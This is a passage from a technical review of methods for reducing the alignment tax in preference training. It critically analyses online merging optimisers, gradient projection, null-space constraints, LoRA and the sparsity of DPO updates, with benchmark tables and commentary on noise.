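With K = 1, this is ordinary online merging. Take the example weight again, with $\alpha=0.1$ and every entry kept. After four steps with K = 1, OnDARE has added the SFT term four times and the weight is 0.0213964. With K = 4, the accumulated Adam change is −0.000004, and OnDARE adds the SFT term only once:

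$$0.0210+0.9\times(-0.000004)+0.1\times0.0010=0.0210964$$

So a larger K weakens the total push unless $\alpha$ rises to compensate.

When K equals the total number of steps, there is one merge, at the end of training. Lu and colleagues say that the method then works as offline merging, but this is not quite true of the relaxed formula. If $\tau_d$ is the total change from DPO, the two results with every entry kept are

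$$\text{offline:}\ \ \theta_r+(1-\alpha)\tau_d\qquad\qquad\text{step-K:}\ \ \theta_r+(1-\alpha)\tau_d+\alpha\,\tau_r$$

Step-K merging adds another share of the SFT difference. At $\alpha=10^{-7}$, both this extra term and the merge itself are negligible. At $\alpha=0.5$, a reasonable value for offline merging, the extra term would move the model past the SFT model by half of the SFT difference. Hu and colleagues saw Gemma's instruction-following deteriorate after a slightly smaller overshoot, although theirs extended the change from all of post-training, not just SFT.

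The reserve rate $p$ causes a similar problem, because a single merge at $p=0.01$ without rescaling would discard 99% of the entries in DPO's total change. The effects of $\alpha$ and $p$ therefore both depend on K, which makes it hard to attribute a difference between two values of K to the timing of the merges alone.

### Memory, adapters and access to the weights

The optimiser has to store $\tau_r$, which is as large as the model. For 7 billion parameters, this takes 14 GB in a 16-bit format or 28 GB in 32-bit. Adam already stores two running averages of the same length, so the extra memory is noticeable but manageable for a developer who can train all the weights.

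Lu and colleagues give lower memory use as another reason for the relaxed formula, since the first formula also needs the pre-trained weights at every step. The saving is smaller than it seems because DPO usually keeps the SFT model in memory as its reference, so a program could store the pre-trained weights instead of $\tau_r$ and calculate the difference when needed.

The method also doesn't work with most LoRA training. LoRA represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two small matrices, and the optimiser updates only those, so there is no full-size update to merge with $\tau_r$. The exception is when the reference model's SFT stage also used LoRA adapters, because the SFT difference can then take the same form. Lu and colleagues suggest GaLore as a way around these limits. GaLore compresses the gradients to save memory but still updates the full matrices, so the shapes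 would match, though the optimiser would still have to store $\tau_r$.

The released code works with FSDP, a PyTorch system that splits a model across several GPUs, but Lu and colleagues had not adapted it to DeepSpeed, a common alternative.

Finally, a developer needs both the pre-trained weights and the weights from just before DPO. A company that trains its own models will have both, but outsiders often won't. Zheng and colleagues found that the developers of several well-known model families, including Llama 3, had released the final preference-trained versions but not the SFT models. When Lu and colleagues tested their optimiser on Llama 3, they used the released Instruct model as the reference, so $\tau_r$ included the effects of earlier preference training as well as SFT. The push may therefore have reinforced some of the changes that cause an alignment tax.

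## What the online merging experiments show

Lu and colleagues compared online merging with plain DPO and several simpler remedies on three models. Their OnDARE version had the highest benchmark average and the highest MT-Bench score on all three. But plain DPO had caused little loss for OnDARE to recover, OnDARE's lead over the best simpler remedy was small, and the gains may not have come from the SFT difference.

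### Models, tests and baselines

The experiments used Qwen1.5 models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. All three were trained on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had ranked pairs of responses. The responses came from other models, so the data were not on-policy.

Lu and colleagues measured retention with 12 public benchmarks: three of mathematics, four of coding, two of reading comprehension, and one each of instruction-following, knowledge and tool calls. They added their own test for unexpected language switches, with 113 translation requests and 131 open-ended questions, most of them in Chinese. Its score is the share of responses that stay in the right language. The benchmark average gives these seven categories equal weight. They measured reward gain with MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval.

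Plain DPO used AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with β = 0.1 and the best of six learning rates, which makes it a reasonably strong baseline. The other baselines, besides LoRA adapters, were:

- tuned β, with values from 10⁻⁵ to 1
- EMA, an exponential moving average of the weights during training, which worked best with a coefficient of 0.001
- ChildTuning, which sets a random part of the gradient to zero at each step, at the same drop rates as online merging
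- offline merging of the SFT and DPO models by linear interpolation, DARE or TIES, with up to 15 combinations of settings for each

If the EMA coefficient is the share of the current weights mixed in at each step, the SFT model still makes up about 39% of the average after 950 steps. EMA would then be close to an offline merge.

### Small leads in the main results

The table gives absolute scores. For each model, it shows the offline merge with the best benchmark average, which was TIES for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and DARE for the other two.

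| Model | Measure | SFT model | Plain DPO | Tuned β | Best offline merge | OnTIES | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | Benchmark average | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| | MT-Bench | 4.37 | 4.59 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| | AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 4.79 | 4.81 | 4.07 | 4.91 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Benchmark average | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| | MT-Bench | 6.97 | 7.18 | 6.95 | 6.97 | 7.10 | 7.30 |
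| | AlpacaEval | 10.71 | 11.66 | 11.74 | 10.31 | 12.57 | 11.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Benchmark average | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 59.3 |
| | MT-Bench | 7.97 | 8.04 | 8.12 | 8.18 | 8.20 | 8.23 |
| | AlpacaEval | 22.92 | 24.10 | 23.08 | 24.28 | 25.67 | 24.94 |

Plain DPO did not lower the benchmark average below the SFT model's on any of the three models, and it raised the larger Qwen model's average by 1.1 points. By this measure, there was no alignment tax for online merging to reduce. The averages therefore show whether online merging adds to DPO's gains, but provide little evidence about whether it prevents a serious loss.

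OnDARE beat the best simpler remedy's benchmark average by 0.1 points on the small Qwen model, 0.5 on the larger one and 0.3 on Llama. The simpler remedies had drawbacks elsewhere, though. Tuning β left the larger Qwen model's MT-Bench score slightly below the SFT model's, and on Llama it eliminated most of the AlpacaEval gain. The best argument for OnDARE is that it was the only method that beat plain DPO on all nine scores.

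Offline merging reduced the AlpacaEval win rate on both Qwen models, as Lu and colleagues expected. On Llama, the DARE merge beat plain DPO on all three measures, so the trade-off that motivated online merging did not appear there.

EMA and ChildTuning had mixed results. EMA gave the larger Qwen model the highest AlpacaEval win rate of any method, 12.92%, but its MT-Bench score of 6.86 was below the SFT model's. On Llama, EMA matched OnDARE's MT-Bench score of 8.22. ChildTuning on Llama came close to OnDARE on both preference measures, with 8.18 on MT-Bench and 25.05% on AlpacaEval, but its benchmark average was 1.1 points lower.

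Lu and colleagues report inconsistent AlpacaEval scores for Llama in their two results tables. In the main text, OnDARE gains 1.57 points over plain DPO, but according to the absolute scores in the appendix, OnTIES gains 1.57 points and OnDARE only 0.84. They probably swapped the two methods in one of the tables.

### Losses in single categories

DPO lowered scores in two categories on each model. The next table shows all six drops, including the small ones, and how three kinds of merging affected them.

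| Model and category | SFT model | Plain DPO | Offline DARE | OnTIES | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, reading comprehension | 52.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, tool calls | 70.8 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 7B, coding | 23.0 | 22.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 7B, staying in one language | 75.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, coding | 39.5 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 38.0 |
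| Llama 3 8B, staying in one language | 41.8 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 41.0 | 48.0 |

OnDARE raised three of the six scores above the SFT model's and almost restored a fourth. It made the other two worse, including tool calls on the small Qwen model, one of the two largest losses. Offline DARE, which merges once at the end, raised four of the six above the SFT model's. It therefore recovered specific losses about as well as merging at every step, but it lost more preference performance on the Qwen models.

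The rise in reading comprehension from 50.8 to 55.7 needs some caution, because the score is the share of the reference answer's keywords that appear in the response. The measure does not penalise extra words, so a model that writes longer answers can score higher without understanding the passage better.

### How much could be noise

Lu and colleagues estimate that the judge's inconsistency gives scores a standard deviation of about 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.5 points on AlpacaEval. The difference between two scores is about 1.4 times as noisy as either score, so the relevant standard deviations for comparing scores are 0.07 and 0.7.

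OnDARE's MT-Bench gains over plain DPO were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.19, two of which are clearly larger than the noise in the judge's scores. Its AlpacaEval gains, reported in the appendix, were 0.05, 0.28 and 0.84 points, none of which is clearly larger than the noise. These noise estimates leave out the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

The benchmark average is also noisy. On Llama, OnDARE beat plain DPO by 1.3 points on average, but the whole gain came from tool calls and the language test, because the changes in the other five categories cancelled out. The language test has only 244 prompts, so OnDARE's 6.6-point improvement there amounts to 16 more responses in the right language. Because the category counts for a seventh of the average, those 16 responses account for about 0.9 of the 1.3 points.

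The offline merges show how unstable this test is. The SFT and DPO versions of Llama scored 41.8 and 41.4, and merging them in three ways produced models that scored 36.9, 42.6 and 45.9. The merges used different settings, but a spread of 9 points between merges of two models with nearly equal scores suggests that a gain of 6.6 points could be partly luck.

OnDARE may also have benefited from the search for settings, since it has a reserve rate and a merging weight to tune as well as a learning rate. If Lu and colleagues chose settings using the same scores they report, the extra settings gave OnDARE more chances of a lucky result.

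### Other losses and weaker KL constraints

The benefit depends on the preference loss. Lu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model with IPO and with KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

| Loss | Optimiser | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | AdamW | 58.1 | 7.06 |
| IPO | OnDARE | 57.0 | 7.09 |
| IPO | OnTIES | 57.3 | 7.34 |
| KTO | AdamW | 58.3 | 7.18 |
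| KTO | OnDARE | 58.6 | 7.46 |
| KTO | OnTIES | 59.3 | 7.42 |

With KTO, OnDARE and OnTIES each improved both measures. With IPO, both lowered the benchmark average relative to the ordinary optimiser, and OnDARE took it slightly below the SFT model's 57.3, which the ordinary optimiser had not done. OnTIES had the higher average with both losses, the reverse of the result with DPO.

A sweep over β gives the clearest evidence that online merging protects a model. At β = 0.1, AdamW and OnTIES gave the larger Qwen model similar scores. At lower values, OnTIES kept a noticeably higher benchmark average. At β = 0.001, AdamW's MT-Bench score had dropped to 6.25, well below the SFT model's, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9.

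A very small β lets DPO updates continue at nearly full strength for much longer, so any other restraint should matter most there. The sweep is therefore good evidence that something in OnTIES restrains the policy. It doesn't show that the SFT difference is responsible, because OnTIES also drops most of each Adam step, and AdamW at a much lower learning rate might have held up too. Lu and colleagues say they searched AdamW learning rates down to 10⁻⁷, which counts against smaller steps as the explanation, but a reserve rate of 1% can shrink the average step by more than this search covered.

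### Dropping almost every update

Lu and colleagues varied the reserve rate $p$ from 1 down to 10⁻⁵ on the small Qwen model. They describe both OnDARE and OnTIES as robust down to 0.0005, where the optimiser discards 99.95% of each update. Below that, OnTIES degraded more than OnDARE.

OnDARE's striking robustness can be explained by how little it would train the model at this setting. With no rescaling, $p=0.0005$ and 950 steps, it would apply an Adam step to a given weight about 0.5 times on average, and roughly 62% of the weights would never receive one, so the policy would stay close to the SFT model. For this model, the SFT version already had the same benchmark average as plain DPO, 41.8, and an MT-Bench score only 0.22 lower. That difference is hard to see in the sweep, which Lu and colleagues plot on an MT-Bench axis running from 1 to 5.

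### The merging weight and the size of the push

A second sweep varied the merging weight α for OnDARE. The scores match the small Qwen model's range. The last two columns, calculated from the printed update rule, give the total share of the SFT difference that training would add.

| α | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | Added in 950 steps, $p$ = 0.01 | Added in 15,250 steps, $p$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
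| 10⁻⁷ | 39.2 | 4.85 | 0.0001% | 0.15% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.1 | 4.79 | 0.0005% | 0.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 41.6 | 4.76 | 0.001% | 1.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.8 | 4.66 | 0.005% | 8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 40.1 | 4.37 | 0.01% | 15% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.2 | 3.13 | 0.05% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 153% |

As the merging weight α rose from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, the benchmark average improved and the MT-Bench score fell, much as when β rises in ordinary DPO. Beyond that, both scores declined, and at 10⁻⁴ the model got the lowest possible grade on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues write that the MT-Bench score rises with α and that the benchmark average peaks at 5 × 10⁻⁷, but neither claim matches their numbers.

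None of the seven settings reproduces the headline result for this model, an average of 42.3 with an MT-Bench score of 4.83. At 10⁻⁷, where Lu and colleagues suggest starting the search, the average was 2.6 points lower than for both the SFT model and plain DPO. The headline run presumably used a different reserve rate or learning rate. Otherwise, results vary between runs by more than the differences in the main table.

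The sweep is harder to explain because the merging adds so little of the SFT difference. With the settings in the example script Lu and colleagues released, which match the first row of the table, 950 steps add only about a millionth of the difference. A change that small should have no visible effect on the model's answers. Even at α = 10⁻⁴, the total is only a thousandth. Other researchers had to extrapolate hundreds of times further than that past an instruction-tuned model before its performance collapsed.

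The collapse would be easier to explain if the optimiser had added more of the SFT difference over the whole run. As printed, the script runs on eight GPUs with one pair on each, giving a batch size of 8 and about 15,250 steps over two epochs. If the optimiser also kept every entry, it would add 76% of the SFT difference at α = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 153% at 10⁻⁴. Hu and colleagues' Gemma model broke down over a similar range of extrapolation. But Lu and colleagues report a batch size of 128 for all their experiments. With that batch size, the optimiser would add less than 10% at the largest α, even if it kept every entry.

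The sweep is evidence that α matters, because the results for seven values of α form a smooth pattern that noise would be unlikely to produce. The printed rule with the example settings cannot easily explain that pattern. Either the sweep used quite different settings, or its code did more than the formula describes. The variable that switches merging on in the script is called USE_EMA, which is a small hint that some version of the code averaged the weights.

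### Dropping or merging?

With the SFT term this small, the dropping of Adam entries is the more obvious candidate for OnDARE's gains.

Comparing OnDARE with ChildTuning should isolate the effect of merging, because Lu and colleagues treat ChildTuning as OnDARE without the SFT term. On MT-Bench, OnDARE scored 0.21 and 0.23 higher than ChildTuning with the Qwen models, well above the noise in the judge's scores, and 0.05 higher with Llama. If the methods differed only in the SFT term, this would be good evidence for merging.

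But they also differ in where they drop entries. Gradient dropout acts before Adam computes its running averages, and OnDARE acts on the finished step. Suppose a weight's gradient is always $g$ and dropout keeps a fraction $p$ of the gradients. Adam's average gradient becomes $pg$ and its average squared gradient $pg^2$, so the typical step is

$$\eta\,\frac{pg}{\sqrt{pg^2}}=\eta\sqrt p$$

for positive $g$. At $p=0.01$, that is 10% of a full step, against an average of 1% for OnDARE. At the same drop rate and learning rate, ChildTuning therefore moves the policy about ten times as far, and the comparison mixes the effect of the SFT term with that of step size.

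A smaller step could easily explain the better retention, but it explains the higher MT-Bench scores less well. A smaller step normally yields less reward, unless plain DPO had already moved the model past its best point, in which case the search over learning rates should have found a lower rate that did better. Random dropping might help in some other way, such as by preventing large coordinated changes, but these experiments do not test that.

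Three further runs would separate the possibilities:

- OnDARE with α = 0 at the same reserve rate and learning rate, which removes only the SFT term
- OnDARE with every entry kept, which removes only the dropping
- OnDARE with a random vector of the same size in place of the SFT difference, which tests whether the direction matters

Lu and colleagues' sweep over reserve rates starts at $p=1$, where OnDARE is almost exactly AdamW plus the SFT push, so they have already done something close to the second run. The score at that setting, reported to two decimal places next to AdamW's, would be more informative than the rest of the sweep.

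### Merging less often

The step-K merging experiments used gaps of 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200 steps between merges on the small Qwen model. As the gap grew, MT-Bench scores for both versions fell towards AdamW's, while the benchmark average declined less. Lu and colleagues conclude that frequent merging matters more for reward than for preventing forgetting.

This is surprising for a method meant to reduce the alignment tax. It suggests that a developer who mainly wants to keep the model's earlier behaviour could merge less often, or only once at the end, without losing much.

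Longer gaps between merges let the model take many complete Adam steps before the optimiser drops anything, which brings training closer to ordinary AdamW. This would explain why the scores approach AdamW's. The SFT term is probably not the cause, because it is too small for the number of merges to matter.

### Use in Qwen models, and replication

The Qwen team put the optimiser into production soon after publishing it. In *Qwen2 Technical Report* its purpose was to reduce the alignment tax, but *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes a different use, training on preference pairs that covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and logical reasoning. The SFT model generated the responses, and the team used those that passed quality checks as chosen responses and those that failed as rejected ones. Training ran at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷, and reinforcement learning with a reward model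 followed.

The two reports show that the method is practical and that its developers trusted it. They are weak evidence that it works, because neither compares it with an ordinary optimiser in its account of the training. The Qwen2.5 preference pairs also mostly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, so a method for limiting changes in style and general ability may have been less necessary.

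Later Qwen models followed other training recipes, and the outlines in their technical reports do not mention online merging. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models go through four stages, which include SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and more SFT to add a mode without reasoning. Smaller models are trained to match the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) outlines SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning for models that take images. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of distillation for the Thinker, the part of the model that handles understanding and text.

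The Qwen3 team still had to protect earlier behaviour. For the added SFT stage, it took the reasoning examples in the training data from the model's own successful answers, so that learning to reply without reasoning would not damage the model's ability to reason.

There seem to be no independent replications of online merging. One would not be very expensive, since each of Lu and colleagues' training runs took about three hours on 64 H800 GPUs. The public repository is a starting point, but its usage example fails as written because it imports the two optimisers under one pair of names and calls them under another. A replication would also have to settle the batch size, which is 8 in the script and 128 in the paper, because training with the smaller batch adds the SFT difference 16 times as often.

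## Restricting which directions an update can take

Online merging adds the same SFT difference at every step, regardless of how that step affects the model's other abilities. Gradient projection instead uses a small set of reference data to estimate which part of each update would harm those abilities, and removes only that part.

### Removing part of the gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the preference loss and $r$ the gradient of a loss on reference data, such as general questions with good answers. A small step $\Delta\theta$ changes the reference loss by about $\langle r,\Delta\theta\rangle$, which is zero if the step is at right angles to $r$. Projection therefore subtracts the part of $g$ that lies along $r$:

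$$\tilde g=g-\langle g,u\rangle\,u,\qquad u=\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

With several reference gradients, the formula becomes $\tilde g=g-U(U^\top g)$, where the columns of $U$ are orthonormal.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g=(1,-2)$ and $r=(3,4)$. Then $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\langle g,u\rangle=-1$, so $\tilde g=(1.6,-1.2)$. The table compares the steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

| | Step | Change in preference loss | Change in reference loss |
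|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (−0.010, +0.020) | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Projected | (−0.016, +0.012) | −0.04 | 0 |

Projection keeps 80% of the progress on preferences and removes the predicted damage, but it would also remove a benefit. If $r$ were (−3, −4), the ordinary step would lower the reference loss by 0.05, while the projected step would be the same as before and leave that loss unchanged.

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries. Here $g$ and $\tilde g$ have the same signs, so projecting the gradient before Adam would barely change the first step. Projecting the step Adam computes would avoid this problem.

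### Two reference sets and a refreshed basis

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies projection to safety training with a method called OGPSA. Its DPO experiments used 10,000 pairs, each with a refusal as the chosen response and an unsafe answer as the rejected one. The reference data were 200 helpfulness examples from UltraFeedback and 200 truthfulness examples from HaluEval, which contrasts correct answers with fabricated ones.

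OGPSA computes one gradient from each reference set, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The two may overlap, so it uses the Gram–Schmidt process to build the basis:

$$u_1=\frac{r_1}{\|r_1\|},\qquad v_2=r_2-\langle r_2,u_1\rangle u_1,\qquad u_2=\frac{v_2}{\|v_2\|}$$

If $v_2$ is very short, the second gradient adds almost nothing new, so the method drops it. The gradients change as the model trains, so OGPSA recomputes the basis every five DPO steps. At a batch size of 128, one epoch is about 78 steps, so OGPSA recomputes the basis about 16 times per epoch. Each basis vector has one entry per model weight, so two of them take 32 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format.

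### Scores before and after DPO

The first four rows measure refusal of harmful requests, and the other six general ability. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: start | DPO | OGPSA | Qwen2.5 7B: start | DPO | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.5 | 81.0 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 87.0 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 15.8 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| Stereotype | 89.9 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
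| StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.9 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 86.6 | 77.9 | 83.7 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 90.7 |
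| AdvGLUE (altered language tasks) | 46.3 | 33.2 | 49.6 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 74.1 |

On Llama, plain DPO lowered the average of the six ability scores from 49.3 to 40.4, while OGPSA kept it at 49.2. On Qwen, plain DPO lowered the average much less, from 56.9 to 55.3, and OGPSA kept it at 56.5.

Averaging the weights of the starting and DPO models preserved nearly as much ability as OGPSA (scores of 48.5 on Llama and 56.2 on Qwen), but the merged models were less safe. On Qwen, the four safety scores averaged 63.3 for the merged model, 72.6 for plain DPO and 78.9 for OGPSA.

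The paper's summary figure makes the improvement look larger because it averages percentage changes from the starting model, which gives the most weight to tests with very low starting scores. On Qwen, the figure rises from 16.7% with DPO to 31.4% with OGPSA, and about 70% of that rise comes from WildChat and SimpleQA. The 1.8-point increase on SimpleQA contributes slightly more than the 8-point increase on WildChat.

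It is also odd that projection improved safety on Qwen, because to first order, removing part of the gradient can only slow progress on the training loss. Preserving general ability may have helped the model recognise harmful requests, but the paper gives no error bars, so some of the improvement could be noise.

It would be useful to know how much of each gradient the projection removed. Bhandari and colleagues found cosines of at most 0.028 between the gradients for two preference objectives. If the cosine were similar here, projecting out one direction would remove less than 0.1% of the gradient's squared length. Removing so little could matter only if the effect built up over many steps.

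### Abilities outside the reference data

Projection cannot directly protect an ability that the reference data do not represent. In an ablation on Qwen, using only the helpfulness gradient left the SimpleQA score at 1.9%, close to that of plain DPO. Using only the truthfulness gradient restored it to 3.2% but lowered the IFEval score to 61.7%, below plain DPO's 63.2%.

Protecting one ability can also protect others. In an SFT experiment, the reference set consisted of 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, yet SimpleQA rose from 0.8% to 3.4% and IFEval from 57.3% to 60.6%. Different abilities may share some gradient directions, or projection may have a broader effect that depends little on the reference data. Repeating the run with random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

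The other main weakness is that projection prevents damage only to first order. A better approximation to the change in the reference loss is

$$\langle r,\Delta\theta\rangle+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature. Projection sets only the first term to zero. If the curvature along the projected step in the example is 100, that step of length 0.02 still raises the reference loss by 0.02. Ten such steps in the same direction raise it by 2, because this damage grows with the square of the distance.

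This matters most for abilities the model has learned well, because the gradient is close to zero near the minimum of a reference loss and almost all the damage comes from curvature. *The Geometry of Forgetting* uses a curvature formula of this kind for the reverse problem, in which later training weakens alignment.

Refreshing the basis helps because the reference gradient changes as the model's weights change, so the next projection can block further movement in a direction that has become harmful. Without a refresh, Qwen's SimpleQA score was 1.5%, no better than with plain DPO. Its score was slightly higher with a refresh every two steps than with one every five, at 3.5%, but its IFEval score fell from 63.4% to 59.9%.

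Two other projection methods have narrower aims and do not directly protect general ability. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes DPO-PG, which addresses likelihood displacement by using a projected gradient to lower the DPO loss while making the chosen response more likely. *OrthAlign* (2025) confines training on a new preference to directions at right angles to those important for earlier preferences, which could help when developers run several rounds of DPO.

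### Preserving a layer's outputs

Null-space methods protect what a layer computes on reference text, not the loss on that text. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix and let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads the reference data. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same, however large the update is. If this holds for every layer the method trains, and the other weights stay fixed, the whole model's outputs on the reference text are unchanged. The guarantee is therefore stronger than a first-order one, but it covers only the reference inputs.

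*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, NSPO, which uses 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. NSPO keeps the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ with eigenvalues below 0.0005, which are directions in which the inputs have almost no component, and projects each gradient onto them. The protection is approximate because those eigenvalues are not exactly zero.

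NSPO uses GRPO instead of DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table gives NSPO's results for Llama 3 8B Instruct alongside those for DPO on safety labels.

| Measure | Start | DPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench (lower is better) | 7.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | 34.2% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
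| MMLU | 63.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.2% |

NSPO avoided DPO's losses in knowledge and mathematics, but not the loss on AlpacaEval. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the projection. In an ablation within GRPO, which isolates it more cleanly, restricting the direction of updates by projection worked better than penalising departure from the reference model. GRPO without a KL penalty made the model safe but damaged its abilities. Adding the penalty protected the abilities but removed much of the safety gain. Replacing the penalty with projection kept most of the safety gain and most of the abilities.

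When Niu and colleagues increased the reference sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved but safety declined, because more reference inputs leave fewer directions for the update to take.

### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turns the overlap between safety and ability into a definition of the tax. The theory concerns a model's internal representations, not its weights. It assumes that moving a representation along one unit vector, $v$, makes the model safer, and that each ability $i$ improves fastest along a unit vector $c_i$. The tax rate is

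$$q=\|P_Cv\|^2$$

where $P_C$ projects onto the subspace spanned by the ability vectors. If training can move the representation by at most a distance $B$, the largest safety gain that leaves every ability unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-q}$. Applying the same formula to the two-weight example gives $q=0.2$, so a projected step as long as the original would keep $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89%, of the progress.

Young's claim that a rate of 1 means any safety gain requires a loss of ability holds only when safety and ability point in opposite directions. Because squaring removes the sign, the rate is also 1 when they point in the same direction, in which case improving one improves the other. The rate measures how closely the two are linked, so predicting a loss also requires the sign.

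The theory makes several predictions:

- Developers could measure each ability's rate, $\langle v,c_i\rangle^2$, before training and predict which abilities will suffer most.
- Accidental overlap should shrink as models get wider, by roughly $m/d$ for $m$ unrelated abilities and $d$ dimensions, while overlap inherent in the tasks should remain.
- Interpolating between two models' weights should give a good trade-off, but not the best possible one.

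Young reports no experiments and does not count the theory's fit with earlier results as evidence. The OGPSA experiments offer a rough check on the prediction that the tax shrinks as models grow. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO lowered IFEval scores by 6.5, 2.2 and 1.1 points, which fits the prediction. But HHH scores rose by 0.8 points on the smallest model and fell by 0.4 and 1.3 on the larger ones. Benchmark scores also test the theory only indirectly, because it is about angles.

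It is also uncertain whether safety has a separate direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* found that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify unsafe behaviour, and found none that selectively controls safety. Young's framework allows for high overlap, but a single vector may describe safety poorly.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA restricts updates more crudely, by limiting how many independent directions the change to each matrix can have, regardless of whether those directions matter for earlier abilities. At rank 8, the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

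Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that restricting the directions of an update can help preserve earlier behaviour. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after instruction tuning on code, a model scored 0.509 on earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. But in mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

The evidence from preference training is less favourable. The next table averages the six general-ability scores from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.

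| Model and training | Start | All weights | LoRA | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 49.3 | 40.4 | 46.6 | 49.2 |
| Qwen, DPO | 56.9 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 49.3 | 43.1 | 32.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 56.9 | 51.8 | 42.9 | 55.0 |

DPO with LoRA caused less forgetting than full DPO on Llama, slightly more on Qwen, and much more on both when SFT came first. The LoRA runs used a learning rate 100 times higher, so a lower rate might have reduced the forgetting. Performance on Yuan's routing task also collapsed even though training changed only adapters, so training few parameters is not enough to protect an ability.

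Other restrictions are aimed more directly at preventing forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises adapter changes in directions where the loss on stand-in data curves sharply, and broader stand-in data reduced forgetting. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoPO, which lets DPO only rotate and stretch the weights, preserving the angles between neurons. RoPO beat DPO by up to 2.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and gave more diverse answers.

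### How sparse DPO's changes are

Ordinary DPO already leaves most stored weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged in the models they examined.

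The training data seem to have the most effect on how sparse the update is. When the responses were unlike what the model would write, DPO left only about 7% of weights unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run barely affected sparsity.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding to bf16, which hides changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. In a GRPO run in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same after an update. At bf16 precision, though, reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for that format and found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against typically 0.6–18.8% after SFT.

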